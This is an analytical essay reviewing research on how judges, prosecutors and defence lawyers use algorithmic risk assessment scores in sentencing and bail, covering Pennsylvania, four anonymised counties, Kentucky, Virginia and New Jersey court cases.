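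Some judges trusted their own experience more than the instrument. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, but that this did not apply to them. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges. Many thought the instrument might help someone younger. Yet most of these judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than the instrument's two-word entry on a form.

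The last concern was delay. A report can take 60 days or longer, and low-risk defendants often face short sentences, so a defendant might wait in jail for the report longer than the sentence would have lasted. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for eight more weeks because of a computer program. This is a substantial objection to the design, since most people with the notation are low risk. A probation officer had feared a surge in requests and was relieved that it never came.

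### Supporters who preferred another instrument

Four of the judges were well-informed advocates of risk assessment, but only one regularly consulted the state's instrument. Some wanted scores at an earlier stage, such as the first hearing after arrest. Others worked in counties where probation officers' reports already included a more detailed assessment developed in Ohio. A self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment liked the state's instrument but found the county's own "shinier and faster". Two of the three probation officers agreed.

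Pruss attributes these judges' behaviour to the way state and county institutions designed the instrument, publicised it and tied it to a report that judges did not value. Distrust of algorithms does not easily explain their behaviour. But a judge may like an assessment without acting on it. Judges told Pruss that reports never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence, even when the reports included the fuller assessment.

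She also learned that probation officers have much freedom in how they write these reports, and that in one county they recommend a specific sentence. This partly supports Brayne and Christin's claim that discretion moves to less visible places, though here it moved because of the county's own instrument, not the one judges ignored.

### The Commission's own figures

*Ghosting the Machine* notes that the Commission looked at its data in 2021 and found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the instrument was introduced. This is useful confirmation because it does not depend on what 15 judges chose to tell a researcher. It is not conclusive, because the instrument started during the pandemic, which disrupted the courts, and because a steady overall rate could hide a change in which defendants got reports.

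A sharper test is possible if the Commission can match its scores to the counties' records of reports. Whenever the notation appears, courts must record on the form whether they received and considered additional information. A person with four points gets the notation and a person with five does not, although their estimated risks are nearly the same. If judges respond to the notation, reports should be noticeably more common at four points than at five. If the judges Pruss met are typical, there should be little difference.

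### The case against building such instruments

Pruss argues that risk assessment instruments take a lot of money and labour to develop, that courts have little of either to spare, and that the instruments have not been shown to do good. Pennsylvania spent most of a decade on one that satisfied the law but had no effect she could detect. Worse, in her view, it gives the false impression that the state has done something about mass incarceration. She would rather see reformers work on ending cash bail, releasing elderly prisoners and funding schools and neighbourhoods.

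She does not estimate the cost, and most of the money has already been spent. The software costs little to run, and probation officers never got the extra work they dreaded because judges ignored the notation it prints. The argument is therefore stronger as advice to a state thinking of building an instrument than as a reason for Pennsylvania to switch this one off.

Pruss points out that instruments elsewhere have had small effects that tended to fade, even where judges used them more and the decision at stake was more important. This is her reply to defenders of risk assessment, who could argue that a better designed instrument, with a more receptive public, might have been used and might have kept people out of prison. The benefits elsewhere were also uneven. In Kentucky, judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia,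 people with scores just above and just below the low-risk cut-off received sharply different sentences.

Her interviews can't settle the matter, because the judges were reacting to an instrument from which the Commission had removed nearly everything they might have used. No one knows whether they would have acted on the visible score in the 2018 draft. Some of the instrument's opponents were glad that score was dropped. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser who had fought the instrument, said after the vote that the final version would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier ones.

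The instrument was still officially in force in September 2026, when the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page listed it as effective since July 2020. The Commission's *Reports and Publications* page includes a revalidation, the check on predictive accuracy that the Code requires every three years. An instrument can pass that check even if no judge reads the form. More recent research has focused on the hearings. In *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Goldrosen and Strange (2025) used the public testimony to study why people distrusted the instrument, and urged policymakers to engage thoughtfully with such objections.

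The Commission cannot simply drop the instrument, because the 2010 mandate was still in the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* in 2026. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB1799* (2019) would have repealed the mandate, but it did not become law.

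## Bail judges in four counties who cite scores when it suits the decision

Few of the Pennsylvania judges noticed the two words on their sentencing forms. A risk score is harder to miss in bail courts because a pretrial officer typically presents it before the lawyers speak. Sino Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed judges in four such courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, which appeared online in October 2024. These judges knew about the scores and had opinions on them. They mentioned a score when it helped them defend a decision and tended not to mention it otherwise.

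Esthappan also argues that judges used scores this way to make harsh decisions look legitimate. The evidence for that claim is much weaker, and some of it suggests leniency.

### Twenty-seven judges and one bond court

The four courts are in large urban counties that the article calls Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Esthappan chose them partly for convenience and partly because they differed in region, politics and risk assessment instrument. Sixty-one judges handled pretrial hearings there, and 27 of them (44 per cent) gave interviews over Zoom between July 2022 and July 2023. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average.

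The sample includes about seven judges per court, compared with three per county in Pruss's Pennsylvania study. That is a large share of a group that seldom talks to researchers. Court administrators circulated the invitations and referred some judges directly, so the sample may lean towards judges on good terms with the administration. Those judges might also speak more favourably than their colleagues about an instrument the administration had adopted.

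Esthappan also interviewed 11 pretrial officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors, but used these interviews only as background and quotes none of them in the article. Quoting them would have provided a useful check, since a public defender who appears before the same judge every week could confirm or contradict the judge's account.

The other check was 50 hours of observation, in person and online, all in Midwest County's bond court. Only five of the 27 judges worked there, fewer than in any other county. For the other 22, the article relies on what they said about their own behaviour.

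Esthappan found from interviews that the same judge might both welcome and dismiss scores in one morning. Esthappan had expected judges to do only one or the other, but instead sorted the material by the pressure a judge was under. Esthappan calls these pressures "institutional logics", meaning taken-for-granted assumptions about what a situation demands. A judge must get through the day's cases, apply the law and keep the public's confidence, and these demands conflict.

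### Too many cases and too little time

Court staff most often said a hearing lasted five minutes, though some said 30 seconds and others 15 minutes. Before it starts, the judge has only the police account of the arrest. One judge described receiving the reports just as the clerk called the case. Judges in three of the counties also complained of a shortage of public defenders, which left some defendants to speak for themselves and left the judge without facts a lawyer would have supplied.

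In these conditions even sceptical judges found the scores useful. Judge Johnson in Midwest County had championed the local instrument because its scores, unlike the lawyers' arguments, were not made on behalf of either side. Judge Williams doubted her county's scores because some of the information came from defendants and the criminal history could be incomplete. She still paid attention to very high or very low scores, but not to middling ones, because she would have expected a middling score for any defendant.

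Judge Brown described two quite different habits. Given time, he would look for the reasons behind a high score and decide whether he agreed with it. When he had just rushed into court and the defendant was already sitting in front of him, he opened the file and jumped to the number. (His example is puzzling as printed. He says that a high score told him the prosecutor probably would not ask for detention, when one would expect the opposite.)

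Brown therefore relied on the score most when he was least able to check it. This shortcut fits Lipsky's account of overloaded officials, but it seems to conflict with the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which found no effect on judges' decisions. Both could be right if such busy mornings are rare, or if a judge in a hurry would have made the same decision from the charge alone.

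These judges described relying on the scores, sometimes reluctantly. Brown went straight to the number, and nobody in the courtroom needed to know. Selective citation appears more clearly under the other two pressures, where a judge has to explain a decision to someone.

### A low score and an extended magazine

All the judges described two conflicting legal duties. They had to impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring a defendant safely back to court, and also to protect the public. Many thought poverty lay behind most of the cases they heard and that social services would do more good than punishment. Judge Davis said her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go, so she imposed restrictive conditions more often than she wanted to.

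Judges said they departed from scores most often when they thought a score overstated or understated the risk, and they gave examples of both. Judge Garcia recalled a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The defendant had a high score and a recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. Garcia rejected the recommendation because the score reflected a long criminal history.

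Garcia also thought the scores left out important factors, such as juvenile records, victims and weapons. Extended magazines, which let a gun hold more ammunition than usual, especially worried her, and she called guns fitted with them "straight up killing machines". Several months after the interview, Esthappan watched her handle six cases in half an hour, using a standard script that other judges also used. The seventh defendant faced felony battery charges involving an extended magazine and had a low score. While the public defender was citing that score to argue for release, Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. She reminded the court of the weapon and said the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

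This hearing is the strongest evidence in the article, because Garcia did in court what her earlier remarks suggested she would do. It is less clearly a case of selective citation. The public defender raised the score, and Garcia answered openly with a fact that the instrument left out, so she was probably not trying to hide her departure from it.

Esthappan sees decisions like this as moral judgements about particular charges, the kind of judgement that data-driven hearings were supposed to replace. That may be too harsh on Garcia. A risk score estimates how likely a new arrest is but gives a judge little information about how much harm would follow. A judge could accept that this defendant would probably not be arrested again and still consider the remaining chance of a shooting too high.

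Such exceptions may not make anyone safer, since bail records suggest that they usually don't improve on the instrument. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges in one American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations between October 2016 and March 2020. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that a small fraction of the judges did better than the algorithm and most did not. Garcia may also do better than the algorithm, but a judge has few ways of finding out.

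Judge Miller advised following the instrument when a defendant is about to get a recognizance bond, which is release on a promise to return, because it would be "more accurate than your gut". A judge who follows this advice already leans towards release before consulting the score, so a low score confirms that leaning. In other cases, Miller compared the instrument to lane markings that a driver sometimes has to cross.

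### Newspapers, voters and an unhappy victim

Judges in South and West counties had to stand for re-election. Many judges described the lopsided risk that Stevenson pointed to, in which a bad release harms a judge more than a needless detention does. Judge Jones said a judge's "worst nightmare" was to set a lower bond for someone who then hurt another person. South County's judges had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in the next day's edition. Judge Anderson said that people who disliked a ruling could shout at her from her front lawn or call her a racist online, and that judicial ethics prevented her from replying.

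Judge Hall valued scores because they kept decisions tied to facts instead of emotions. He also admitted that judges sometimes use the score to justify something a victim doesn't want. When a victim wants the defendant locked up, the judge can explain that a risk assessment and the statute guide the decision, and set a bond accordingly.

This is the article's clearest account of using a score to deflect blame. Hall presents the decision to the victim as the result of a procedure, although he could lawfully have decided otherwise. He is also admitting something against his own interest, which makes his account more credible than a judge's assurance that scores are one factor among many.

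In Midwest County, Esthappan heard judges open most public hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. Judges cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do. When it didn't, they habitually said "despite the" score and added a perfunctory moral remark about the case.

The stock phrase suggests that judges follow a routine rather than think afresh about each defendant. But a judge who says "despite" is still more open than one who leaves the score out, because it goes on record, where a defence lawyer can use it. The article gives no count of how often judges used the phrase, how often they said nothing about an unfavourable score, or which way those decisions went. Fifty hours of hearings would probably have been enough for a rough count of all three.

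### Whether the scores mainly justify harshness

Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimize punitive sanctions. Sorting the article's examples by score and decision shows that particular cases support little of this conclusion.

| Score | Decision | What the judge did with the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lenient | Cited it | Judge Hall, against a victim's wishes |
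| Low | Harsh | Overrode it, giving a reason | Judge Garcia, extended magazine |
| High | Lenient | Dismissed it as a product of old convictions | Judge Garcia, 62-year-old with crack cocaine |
| High | Harsh | Cited it | No specific case |

Hall did not give the score in his example, but a high one would have been of little use to him. The last row matters most for the conclusion. Judges surely do cite high scores when they detain people, but the article gives no example.

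Another difficulty is that judges have little need of a score to defend detention to voters if, as Esthappan writes, they face no political consequences for harsh decisions that go against one. They need a score to defend releasing somebody, which is how Hall used his.

Judges may still need to defend harsh decisions to other audiences. Because the law calls for the least restrictive conditions, a high score can help a judge explain why lighter ones would not be enough. The opening announcement may make everything that follows seem scientific, including detentions that go against the scores. A high score also makes release riskier for the judge's career, since a reporter could later point out that the judge had been warned. A nervous judge might then choose detention without citing anything.

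All of this is plausible, and the last possibility deserves particular attention because interviews and observation would not easily detect it. But Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not measure release outcomes, so evidence of how scores affect decisions has to come from other places.

### Decisions in Kentucky, Virginia and New Jersey

Kentucky provides an unusually clean test of whether judges use recommendations to shield themselves from blame. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a study of the state by Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 Kentucky's instrument gave defendants up to 24 points. Judges saw only a label, which was low risk for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. That June the legislature passed a law that recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation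 for high-risk ones.

The instrument stayed the same, so judges knew no more about any defendant than before. Albright compared defendants who scored 13 points, and now came with a recommendation, with those who scored 14 and did not. A single missed hearing over a traffic offence could account for the difference. After the law, decisions to set no money bail rose by 50 per cent for defendants just below the cutoff and did not change for those just above it.

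Albright's explanation is that if a defendant released without bail went on to commit a crime, some of the blame could now fall on the legislature. Hall described the same fear of blame, and in Kentucky it produced leniency. Some judges may instead have acted out of respect for the legislature, and others may have taken the law as a sign of what their colleagues would do. The bail records cannot separate these motives from fear of blame, but under each explanation judges were responding to the recommendation rather than the prediction behind it.

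Judges had also been far from following the recommendation before the law, which limited the effect. In the months before it, nine cases in ten had a low or moderate label, and judges set no money bail in only 32 per cent of those. Many defendants with these labels therefore still faced money bail afterwards, which is consistent with the small, temporary fall in detention that Stevenson found across the state.

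Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences for sex offenders in Virginia became less severe after judges began to receive risk assessments. According to *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*, they found it more plausible that judges were using low-risk assessments as a "shield", much as Hall did with the victim, than that judges had learned they were overestimating how dangerous these defendants were.

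A recommendation can protect officials from blame without helping the defendant. McKay notes that new recommendations in another setting increased immigration detention. Officials may follow a recommendation for the protection it offers, whatever it recommends. If so, whoever writes the recommendations largely decides whether the result is release or detention.

*Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) found evidence of harsh decisions in a New Jersey courtroom. It compared judges' decisions with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment in 330 cases observed in virtual detention hearings. The judges often departed from the recommendations. Most defendants, including some with lower risk scores, went to jail or received the most restrictive form of monitoring. Because these were detention hearings, the cases were probably more serious than typical bail cases, and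 judges in other courtrooms may decide differently.

This partly supports Esthappan's account of harshness, but the mechanism is different. Judges in New Jersey imposed severe conditions by setting scores aside, while those in Kentucky and Virginia seem to have used favourable assessments to support leniency. On this evidence, judges who already want to release someone can use a low score to support the decision, but the score does little to stop them if they want to detain. A court could still be harsh if enough of its judges prefer detention.

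Selective use of scores could also lead judges to treat defendants unequally. Esthappan argues that better data and fairer formulas cannot remove the bias that enters when a judge chooses which scores to follow. Consistent with this concern, Anwar and colleagues found that racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often. This suggests that an instrument's effect on equality depends partly on which recommendations judges choose to follow, but it does not prove that selective citation caused the disparities, because judges who depart from recommendations may differ in other ways.

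### Judges who say they agree

*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports more favourable accounts. The researchers interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early, and every judge found some value in it. The study started from a psychological theory that judges decide quickly and by intuition, and need something to interrupt them so that they can check the hunch. A risk score might provide that interruption.

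The most enthusiastic judges liked having the important facts in one place on a busy day, but they mostly recommended the instrument for younger and less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they tended to see the score as confirming a decision they had already made. Similarly, many judges told Pruss in Pennsylvania that the instrument might help others.

This is a problem for the theory, because a score can't interrupt a hunch if the judge looks at it after deciding and gives it weight only when it matches the decision. The confirmation that DeMichele and colleagues describe is close to what Esthappan calls selective invocation, though it happens in the judge's thinking instead of in open court. One judge who praised the instrument would override it when a defendant had known mental health problems or faced a weapons charge.

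Judges in these cities also departed from recommendations, sometimes to be more lenient and sometimes to be stricter. One was inclined to override them for people repeatedly charged with public nuisance offences, who had high scores because they often missed hearings. She thought keeping them in jail was counterproductive. In domestic violence cases, several judges wanted police reports and the victim's statement before they would trust a favourable recommendation.

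One judge estimated that judges are right half the time, the instrument about 60 per cent of the time, and the two together about 80 per cent. The researchers did not test these figures, which seem to be guesses. Angelova and her colleagues' results give little support to the 80 per cent figure, since most judges in the city they studied who could combine the algorithm with their own judgement did no better than the algorithm alone.

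In an earlier survey by the same team, from 2019, 63 per cent of judges said they often agreed with the instrument's recommendations, and none said they always did. Seventy-nine per cent said the instrument always or often informed their release decisions. Esthappan cites the second figure as the share of judges who usually decided in line with the recommendations, but the question was only whether the instrument informed their decisions. A judge can consider a recommendation and still decide against it, as happened in Garcia's courtroom.

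The survey also had features that may have encouraged favourable answers. It covered 42 judges in a convenience sample. The foundation that had developed the Public Safety Assessment supplied the first contacts and sent a reminder. More than half of all respondents, including lawyers and pretrial staff, worked in places that had used the instrument for a year or less, and enthusiasm for a new instrument can fade. Even if the answers are accurate, they are what one would expect from judges who cite scores selectively. A judge who already agreed with the recommendation in most cases could truthfully report frequent agreement without ever changing a decision.

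Eighty-eight per cent of the judges rated a weapon as extremely or very important to the release decision, which helps to explain the extended magazine case. The Public Safety Assessment does not count weapons, and 36 per cent of judges listed its lack of attention to the charge as a weakness. Judges who override a low score because of a gun are therefore acting on a widely shared view of what the instrument leaves out.

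### Relief from guessing

Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, give the most positive account. They studied Eau Claire County in Wisconsin, which used a three-question screening tool at arrest and then COMPAS, a commercial instrument with 137 questions, for people who did not screen as low risk. Drawing on the economist Frank Knight, they argue that a score appears to move the judge from uncertainty, where the odds of an outcome are unknown, to risk, where the odds are known but the outcome is not.

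Interviewees described this as a relief. One compared sentencing without an assessment to throwing darts, and said the instruments "bring a level of certainty" that had been missing. A score can't provide that certainty, because it is only a probability. Another interviewee said judges now began by asking whether anyone had done a COMPAS assessment, and wanted a reason if nobody had.

The scores seem to have helped some defendants. A first-time defendant accused of delivering marijuana might now get a deferred agreement instead of a felony conviction, because the prosecutor concluded from a low score that the person was not a serious dealer.

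Hartmann and Wenzelburger had also expected officials to welcome a way to shift blame to the software, but none of their interviewees mentioned it. This is weak evidence that the motive was absent, because there were only six interviews, not all with judges, and the researchers did not ask about blame directly. They concede that people may have kept quiet about it. Most of the six had also helped decide whether and how to introduce the instruments, in a county that had won a place in a national programme for evidence-based decisions, so they had reasons to speak well of the result.

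One official came close to the missing motive, saying that using all the available information let a person decide "with a clear conscience", even though the decision might turn out wrong. This is protection against self-reproach, whereas Hall wanted protection against a victim's anger. In practice, relief from uncertainty and cover against blame may be hard to tell apart, because a judge who is unsure before the hearing can find a score reassuring and cite it afterwards to anyone who complains.

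### What a made-up case leaves out

A more recent experiment found that structured guidelines did not change how likely professionals were to choose release or bail. Knes and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, gave 146 professionals three invented cases and varied the details at random. Participants rated how likely they were to release the defendant on a promise to return, set bail, order supervision or detain. They were less likely to choose release when there was no defence lawyer at the first hearing or when the court still used traditional money bail.

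The first of these fits what judges told Esthappan about the shortage of public defenders. If not having a lawyer makes release less likely, a court can adopt a good instrument and still lose some of the benefit because no lawyer is there to use the score in arguing for release. Knes and colleagues draw a similar lesson about money bail and recommend limiting judges' freedom to impose it where a risk assessment is available.

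Only about 8 per cent of the participants were judges, a dozen people at most, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges in particular. Unlike judges under the Kentucky reform, participants could not be blamed for releasing a defendant, because the defendants were invented. That may explain the opposite results. If recommendations work mainly by protecting judges from criticism, they should matter in a real courtroom and have little effect in a survey. The small number of judges could explain the difference just as well.

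Judges' views in the interviews also varied with local conditions. South County's judges were more sceptical of the scores than judges elsewhere, and they barely knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores. In Northwest and Midwest counties, new laws were about to abolish money bail, and judges there worried more about how the public would see the scores. Those laws had not taken effect when Esthappan chose the counties, so judges there may since have changed what they say about scores and when.

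## Prosecutors and defence lawyers who argue over scores in bail hearings

In the extended magazine case, the public defender brought up the low score. The judges in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* who cited scores when it suited them were open to criticism, because a judge is supposed to be neutral. Lawyers are supposed to take a side, so a defence lawyer who praises one client's score and attacks the next client's is doing the job properly.

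Cierra Robson, a sociologist then at Harvard, studied how lawyers in New Jersey argue over risk scores in bail hearings. For her dissertation, *Risk Roulette*, she observed pretrial hearings, interviewed prosecutors and defence lawyers, and used archival records, with data on more than 560 cases. In an essay from the same research, *Dismantling the Master's Algorithm* (2024), she reports that the state judiciary refused to let her interview judges or see how it trains them to use the scores, so she could watch what judges did but has only indirect evidence of their reasons.

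### Low scores and a recommendation to detain

New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail in January 2017. Under the new law, pretrial officers must complete a Public Safety Assessment within 48 hours for anyone police hold in jail on a warrant. The state's release conditions matrix, the Decision Making Framework, then turns the scores into a recommendation. Recommendations range from release without conditions to no release, with monthly telephone calls and electronic monitoring in between.

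The framework bases its recommendation on the current charge as well as the scores. For some charges, including first-degree robbery, carjacking and sexual assault, it recommends no release whatever the scores are. Other serious charges raise the recommended monitoring by one level. Robson argues that earlier research treated the score and the recommendation as the same thing, when they can contradict each other.

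The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) describes a hearing in which the prosecution and defence argued over risk scores. In November 2016, someone robbed a man of $25 in Newark and fired three shots at him, all of which missed. Police matched fingerprints on the victim's car to Hassan Travis, and the victim later picked out his photograph. Travis had no convictions, no pending charges and no missed court dates. He scored 1 out of 6 on both scales, the lowest possible score. But the charge was first-degree robbery, so the framework recommended against releasing him.

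At the hearing in June 2017, the prosecutor stressed the violence, the fingerprints and identification, the threat to the victim, and the recommendation. The defence pointed out that Travis had turned himself in, had a job and strong local ties, and had no record. His clean record was also why his scores were low. Each side therefore used the part of the assessment that helped it, though the defence seems to have relied more on the facts behind the scores than on the scores themselves.

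The judge ordered detention and gave several reasons, including the seriousness of the charges and the recommendation. These two reasons were not independent, because the recommendation followed automatically from the robbery charge. The judge also found that Travis had a "great motive to flee", although his score put him in the group least likely to miss court.

The state Supreme Court later called the case a close call. It did not decide whether the judge was right, because Travis had already pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery, but it changed the court rule that had let judges rely on a recommendation alone. A recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder or a crime that carries a life sentence.

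According to Robson, defence lawyers now use this ruling to object when a charge produced the recommendation. She describes these clients as having especially high scores, but Travis had the lowest scores possible. The slip is easy to make, since even the court wrote that "the PSA" recommended against his release. A prosecutor who tells a judge that the risk assessment recommends detention may be describing the official report accurately while giving the impression that a statistical model rated the defendant as dangerous.

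There is still a reasonable case for taking the charge into account. As in Judge Garcia's courtroom, a low score does not show how serious a new offence might be, and the state judiciary has said that the framework reflects how much risk the system will tolerate for certain crimes. But the legislature had already made a different choice by presuming release for everyone except people charged with murder or a crime carrying a life sentence. Justice Barry Albin pointed out this conflict in a separate opinion and hoped that the court would reconsider the framework.

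### A "sanitized assessment"

The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey vs. C.W.* (2017) describes a case from the first month of the new system in which the defence relied more directly on the scores. C.W., aged 20, faced a charge of attempted sexual assault of a child. He scored 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest, and the framework recommended against release.

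The prosecutor in C.W.'s case argued that this was one of the times the instrument failed to account for a defendant's history and the seriousness of the crime. Its scores leave out juvenile records, and C.W. had a juvenile record for a similar offence. He had also broken the terms of his probation twice and received three years in juvenile detention. His lawyer responded that the instrument had given a reliable "sanitized assessment" of his history.

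I find the prosecutor's argument persuasive. A 20-year-old has had only two years to acquire an adult record, so we can learn little from the lack of one. The defence lawyer also concedes part of the point by calling the history "sanitised", which implies that something was removed.

The trial judge referred to C.W.'s low scores and released him to home detention with electronic monitoring, but didn't explain why the court was departing from the recommendation. The Appellate Division told the judge to reconsider. It held that the judge should have given an explanation and that juvenile history could count, sometimes heavily.

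### Why judges have to listen

New Jersey law gives both sides many points to argue. Judges must consider the risk assessment and its recommendation before deciding on release. They may also consider the nature of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the danger to other people, the chance of obstruction, and the defendant's history, including health, family, work, finances and past drug use. A judge who releases someone against the recommendation must explain why in the release order.

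The legislature required judges to use an algorithm, but distrusted it enough to require them to weigh other accounts of risk as well. Robson calls this "institutional algorithmic aversion" and argues that it gives the people around the judge discretion they can use to undo progressive reforms.

The law may be less hostile to risk scores than the term "aversion" suggests. Even a legislature that trusted the instrument completely would want judges to hear about the evidence, because a formula based on nine facts cannot establish whether a witness identified the right man. Letting judges look beyond the score also helps defendants. To win a detention order, a prosecutor must normally show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough, and a defence lawyer can respond by pointing to a place in a treatment programme or a weakness in the case.

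The other appeal in the Supreme Court's 2018 decision shows that lawyers can use such arguments to get a mistake corrected. Jonathan Mercedes, who faced drug charges, scored 5 for risk of missing court and 6 for risk of a new arrest, partly because the report counted an earlier shooting case as a pending charge. His lawyer said this was "almost like double-dipping", since Mercedes had not known about the shooting charges. The trial judge agreed to consider how the scores had been produced and ordered his release.

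The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the lawyer that the report was wrong, but for a different reason. Under the instrument's definition, it doesn't matter whether the defendant knows about an earlier charge. The shooting charges did not count because Mercedes had not yet been arrested for them or given a court date at the time of the alleged drug offence. The error may have come from a complaint that gave the wrong arrest date. But the court also thought the trial judge had given too little weight to Mercedes's nine missed court appearances, and sent the case back.

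### Arguing both ways

Robson divides lawyers' arguments into two kinds. In a substantive attack, a lawyer argues that the assessment is wrong about this defendant, for instance because it leaves out housing problems or successful treatment for addiction. In a procedural attack, a lawyer argues that the court should not use the assessment in this way, even if the arithmetic is right. For example, a defence lawyer might object that the prosecution never handed over the score, or that the recommendation rests only on the charge.

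*Dismantling the Master's Algorithm* reports that the same lawyer may argue on the same day that the assessment is accurate for one defendant and inaccurate for another. Lawyers praise its statistical validity and say that it covers most of what matters when the score helps their case, but check the calculation and try to play down whatever raised the score when it hurts their case. Lawyers who reject the algorithm altogether lose credibility with the court.

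Some of this account comes from a 2016 training manual in which the state public defender's office and two advocacy groups tell lawyers to be ready to argue about a score's accuracy whether it is high or low. The manual is good evidence that defence lawyers learned to argue both ways before the new system began, but not of how often they do so. Robson's observations and interviews support the broader point that lawyers use the assessment however it suits their case.

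Lawyers' private opinions of the algorithm varied more than their arguments in hearings suggest. In ten early interviews, some strongly opposed it, some preferred it to the old bail system, and others thought it generally fair. A researcher who only watched hearings might wrongly assume that lawyers believed everything they argued.

Lawyers also respond to individual judges. They know which judges follow the algorithm strictly and which detain or release regardless of it. A lawyer who gets an unfavourable judge may use a short adjournment in the hope of getting a different one. This tactic probably disadvantages the defence more than the prosecution, because the client waits in jail. In the C.W. case, the defence lawyer turned down an adjournment for that reason, even though it would have given him time to get missing evidence.

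Lawyers can also put pressure on a judge by appealing repeatedly. Appeals at this stage rarely succeed, but lawyers told Robson that judges hate them and that enough appeals can change how a judge decides later cases. One lawyer spoke of "appeal season". Without interviews with judges, it is hard to know whether the appeals have this effect.

### Whether the arguments change decisions

Robson found that judges usually responded in predictable ways when the score and the recommendation disagreed, but that these patterns were weaker in the rare hearings where lawyers did not make certain arguments. This is the best evidence that argument matters, and it suggests that judges partly rely on lawyers to make sense of the conflict. But lawyers may leave out these arguments because a case is unusually clear or because they have already reached an agreement, so these hearings could differ from the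 rest in other ways.

Torres and colleagues found that the number of alleged offences and a defendant's current monitoring status helped predict when New Jersey judges would depart from recommendations. Prosecutors would naturally stress these facts, but judges can also read them in the file. The pattern is consistent with Robson's account, but it doesn't show that anyone's argument caused the departures.

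Arguments were less common in hearings about supervised release. In *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, Rengifo and colleagues (2021) studied a random sample of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended monitoring in 16 per cent of cases. Judges granted most of these requests, which led to closer supervision.

Judges also took shortcuts. In 39 per cent of cases the observers noted at least one sign of a reduced review, such as not telling the defendant the risk scores or the monitoring conditions. This figure combines several shortcuts, so the share of hearings in which the judge left out the scores could be much smaller. Older defendants and most Latino defendants received a more limited review. A defendant who never hears the score is unlikely to notice that it rests on a wrong entry, and must depend on the lawyer to check.

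The low rate of prosecutors' requests doesn't show that they usually accepted the instrument's advice, because these hearings concerned supervision after release. Prosecutors who wanted to keep someone in jail had to file a motion for detention. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court, they filed such motions in 44 per cent of warrant cases in 2017 (19,366 of 44,319). Prosecutors withdrew some motions and courts dismissed others, which left 14,016 hearings. Judges ordered detention in 57 per cent of those.

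A prosecutor's decision to file for detention may matter more than anything they say at the hearing, because a judge can order detention only if the prosecutor asks for it. Prosecutors also see a preliminary risk assessment earlier, when they help decide whether to hold a person on a warrant or release them with a date to return. Observers in the courtroom don't see prosecutors make either decision.

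### Lawyers who distrust the same instrument in Virginia

Garrett, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Valid or Voodoo?*, asked lawyers in Virginia what they thought of risk assessment in sentencing and plea bargaining, though not in bail hearings. They interviewed 30 people to find out why prosecutors and defence lawyers in an earlier survey of 70 people there had disagreed about what role a person's risk of reoffending should play.

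The researchers traced the lawyers' disagreement about using risk to their jobs. Prosecutors saw themselves as serving the community, while defence lawyers served the defendant. But *Valid or Voodoo?* also reports that both groups were openly sceptical of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, the instrument Virginia uses to predict reoffending. Their different roles don't explain this shared scepticism.

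This scepticism could matter a lot in plea bargaining, where no judge has to consider the score. A defence lawyer can cite a low score to argue for leniency, but that is unlikely to persuade a prosecutor who thinks the instrument is unreliable. In court, the same prosecutor faces a judge who may take the score seriously. Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia sentencing records that judges did respond to risk scores.

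### What prosecutors gain

Prosecutors can benefit from citing the assessment, attacking it or leaving it out. A prosecutor who cites a recommendation against release can present detention as a neutral agency's advice rather than the state's demand. The judge then has to justify any release in writing, which gives a busy judge a small reason to agree to detention.

When a score is low, prosecutors can object that the instrument leaves out relevant information. In October 2016, before the system started, the state Attorney General issued a directive that listed these omissions, including a defendant's juvenile record, out-of-state cases, gang membership and the strength of the evidence. Prosecutors still have to find and present the missing information, and this extra work may be one reason they accept the recommended monitoring in most routine cases.

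Sometimes neither the scores nor the recommendation helps the prosecution. A case summary from the New Jersey Courts describes two men accused of beating an acquaintance with beer bottles. Both scored 1 for the risk of missing court and 2 for the risk of a new arrest, neither had a record, and the recommendation was release with monthly reporting. Prosecutors asked for detention anyway, arguing that the men might flee because they were undocumented immigrants, a fact the instrument doesn't count. They could not ignore the assessment, as a prosecutor in Christin's study did, because New Jersey judges must consider it.

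Prosecutors may also be able to influence the recommendation before the hearing through their choice of charge. Some charges automatically lead to a recommendation against release, whatever the two scores are, so a prosecutor who wanted that recommendation would have a reason to choose a more serious charge. Travis faced a first-degree robbery charge and later admitted second-degree robbery, which was not on the automatic list. That doesn't show that anyone overcharged him, since someone had fired a gun, plea bargains often reduce charges, and his weapons charges might have led to the same recommendation.

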